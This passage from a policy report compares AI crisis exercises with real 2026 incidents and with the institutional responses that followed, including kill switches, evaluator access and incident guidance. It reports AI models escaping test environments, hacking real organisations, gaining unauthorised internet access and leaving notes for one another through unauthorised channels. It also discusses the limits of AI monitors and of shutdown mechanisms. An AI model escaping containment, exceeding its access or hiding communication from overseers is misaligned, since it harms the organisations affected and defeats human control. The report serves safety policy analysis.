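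OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, but said it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, so the evidence of its involvement comes from Curi's reporting. Neither company has disclosed who plays, whether governments or customers take part, who may order a shutdown in the scenario, or what the company changed afterwards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the exercises have led either company to fix many serious problems or none.

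If the exercises mainly produce briefings for Congress, they may change legislation before they change any company's ability to end a crisis, which would be an unusual result for an emergency exercise.

### Four requests, two years later

Government exercises produced several requests that outsiders can compare with what exists in early December 2026:

| What players wanted | What exists | What is still missing |
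|---|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis | American advice that AI developers score the severity of incidents | A common scale, and a link from the score to government action |
| Independent experts who can judge an AI system | Government AI centres, and outside evaluators working inside some companies | Access that does not depend on a company's consent |
| Plans for shutting down selected machines | Shutdown systems at individual AI companies | A way to stop machines that belong to many owners |
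| A private channel to China that officials have already used | A US-China channel for AI incidents, announced in September | Public evidence that anyone has tested it |

All four requests have had some sort of answer, but no organisation is known to have said that an exercise was the reason.

The advice on severity comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices published in October by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, in line with the government's current vocabulary. It advises organisations that train or test advanced agents to set clear criteria for incidents and near-misses and to score their severity. But it leaves a common scoring method for future work, so two companies could give the same event different scores.

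Officials in the FlowGPT exercises wanted a national threshold, which a company's internal score does not provide. A government could connect the two, for instance by requiring that any incident above a certain score be reported to a named minister within an hour. The October guidance includes a practice on notifying the government, but following it is voluntary.

Governments can now call on more technical expertise, including a centre at the Department of Commerce and another at the NSA, both of which helped write the guidance. Not all such bodies were created because of the exercises. The UK AI Security Institute helped run the FlowGPT exercises, so it existed before any official taking part in them asked for independent experts.

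Outside evaluators have also gained better access to companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says it has given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Evaluators have this access only if the companies agree to it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics say the two companies rely too heavily on a small circle of research groups when they could use established cybersecurity firms.

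Even a good evaluator may learn little if the records come from another AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people could not read so much data. The October guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. In a crisis, officials would need to know whether the monitor could make the same mistakes as the model it was monitoring.

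Shutdown has received more attention than any other request. The guidance recommends ways to quickly block or stop an agent's activity, and automatic responses to situations defined in advance. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building their own emergency shutdown mechanisms, but that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Curi mentions a bipartisan bill that would require a kill switch on advanced AI, and experts who doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

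That doubt matters because the players in Robot Insurgency wanted to stop infected machines across a whole country, which goes well beyond stopping one company's model. A laboratory can cut the power to its own computers, but it has no authority over a water company's pumps.

The United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This closely resembles what players in RAND's exercise had asked for the year before. Some of those players were current or former officials, so the exercise could have influenced the negotiations. But rival powers have set up crisis hotlines since the 1960s, so diplomats could have thought of this one on their own. Without a statement from someone involved, we can't tell whether the exercise contributed to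 the agreement.

The two governments could test the channel with little effort by sending each other an invented incident report every few months and timing the reply. It would help if one report described an incident in which there was no attacker and every agent followed its instructions, since the other side might otherwise assume that a message about an AI incident is an accusation.

### What changed after real incidents?

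OpenAI has made the best documented changes after an AI incident. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August, according to Axios.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

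The link between the internet access and the September pause is stated. A link between the internet access and the halt system is plausible because the system addresses the same sort of failure, but engineers may have started work on it earlier. OpenAI's private exercises could also have contributed.

The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order to halt. If noticing the problem and deciding to halt takes an hour, the halt itself accounts for less than 1% of the total delay. Under the October guidance, senior executives should also be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after someone has explained the risks to them. This is reasonable for a restart, when there is time, but risky for an emergency stop at night. A company could use a short exercise to find out whether the engineer on duty is allowed to give the order alone.

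Incidents seem to have influenced the government as well. Johnson reports that the October guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. NIST was already working on AI incidents because the White House's AI Action Plan had assigned it that work. In May, Raunak and Cihon planned one set of recommendations on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. Their examples of malfunction included invented facts, flattery of users and failures in critical infrastructure, but not escapes from test environments.

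By October, NIST and its partners had written ten practices about incidents during training and evaluation. The summer's events probably did not start the government's work, but they appear to have changed its focus. Some of the practices address specific problems, such as agents leaving notes for one another through unauthorised channels. This is more detailed than most of what the government exercises produced, perhaps because investigators had real logs to study.

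### Which moved institutions more?

On the public record, AI exercises have changed less than real incidents have. The exercises produced a voluntary playbook and a definition that NIST borrowed. Incidents stopped training at one of the leading AI companies. New controls there and federal guidance written for the same kind of failure followed.

The comparison is unfair to exercises because OpenAI could change its own computers as soon as its managers agreed, while CISA could only ask companies to cooperate. A fairer test would compare OpenAI's incidents with its rehearsals, but those rehearsals are secret.

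It also overstates how often incidents lead to change. According to Johnson, researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If there were 1,000 and ten led to reforms, only 1% of the escapes changed anything. Organisations can ignore a near-miss as easily as an after-action report, and the incidents that did lead to change were probably those that became public, hurt an outsider or alarmed a senior manager.

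An earlier exercise may also give people a plan to act on once an incident has made them willing to act. The AI companies are counting on this when they prepare arguments for Congress to use after a disaster. CISA's playbook could have provided such a plan in the summer of 2026, but its designers had rehearsed the threats they could see in 2024, and it did not cover AI systems that attack others.

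Reforms that follow an incident have the same weakness, since they address what has just happened. The October guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around their operator's limits. The drug shortage described earlier would not count, even though patients are turned away, because the fifty hospitals' agents all order what they are supposed to and stay within their limits. NIST's broader category of harm from the "use" of an AI system might include it, but none of the examples on Raunak and Cihon's slides involves agents that each work correctly.

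Incidents are now leading to more exercises. The October guidance recommends drills and simulations for control incidents, and the G7 approved its AI exercises after the alarm over Claude Mythos. Many of the next scenarios will therefore probably involve escaped models and AI-driven hacking. Exercises may not include a crisis among agents that follow their instructions until after one has happened, unless an organiser deliberately adds it.
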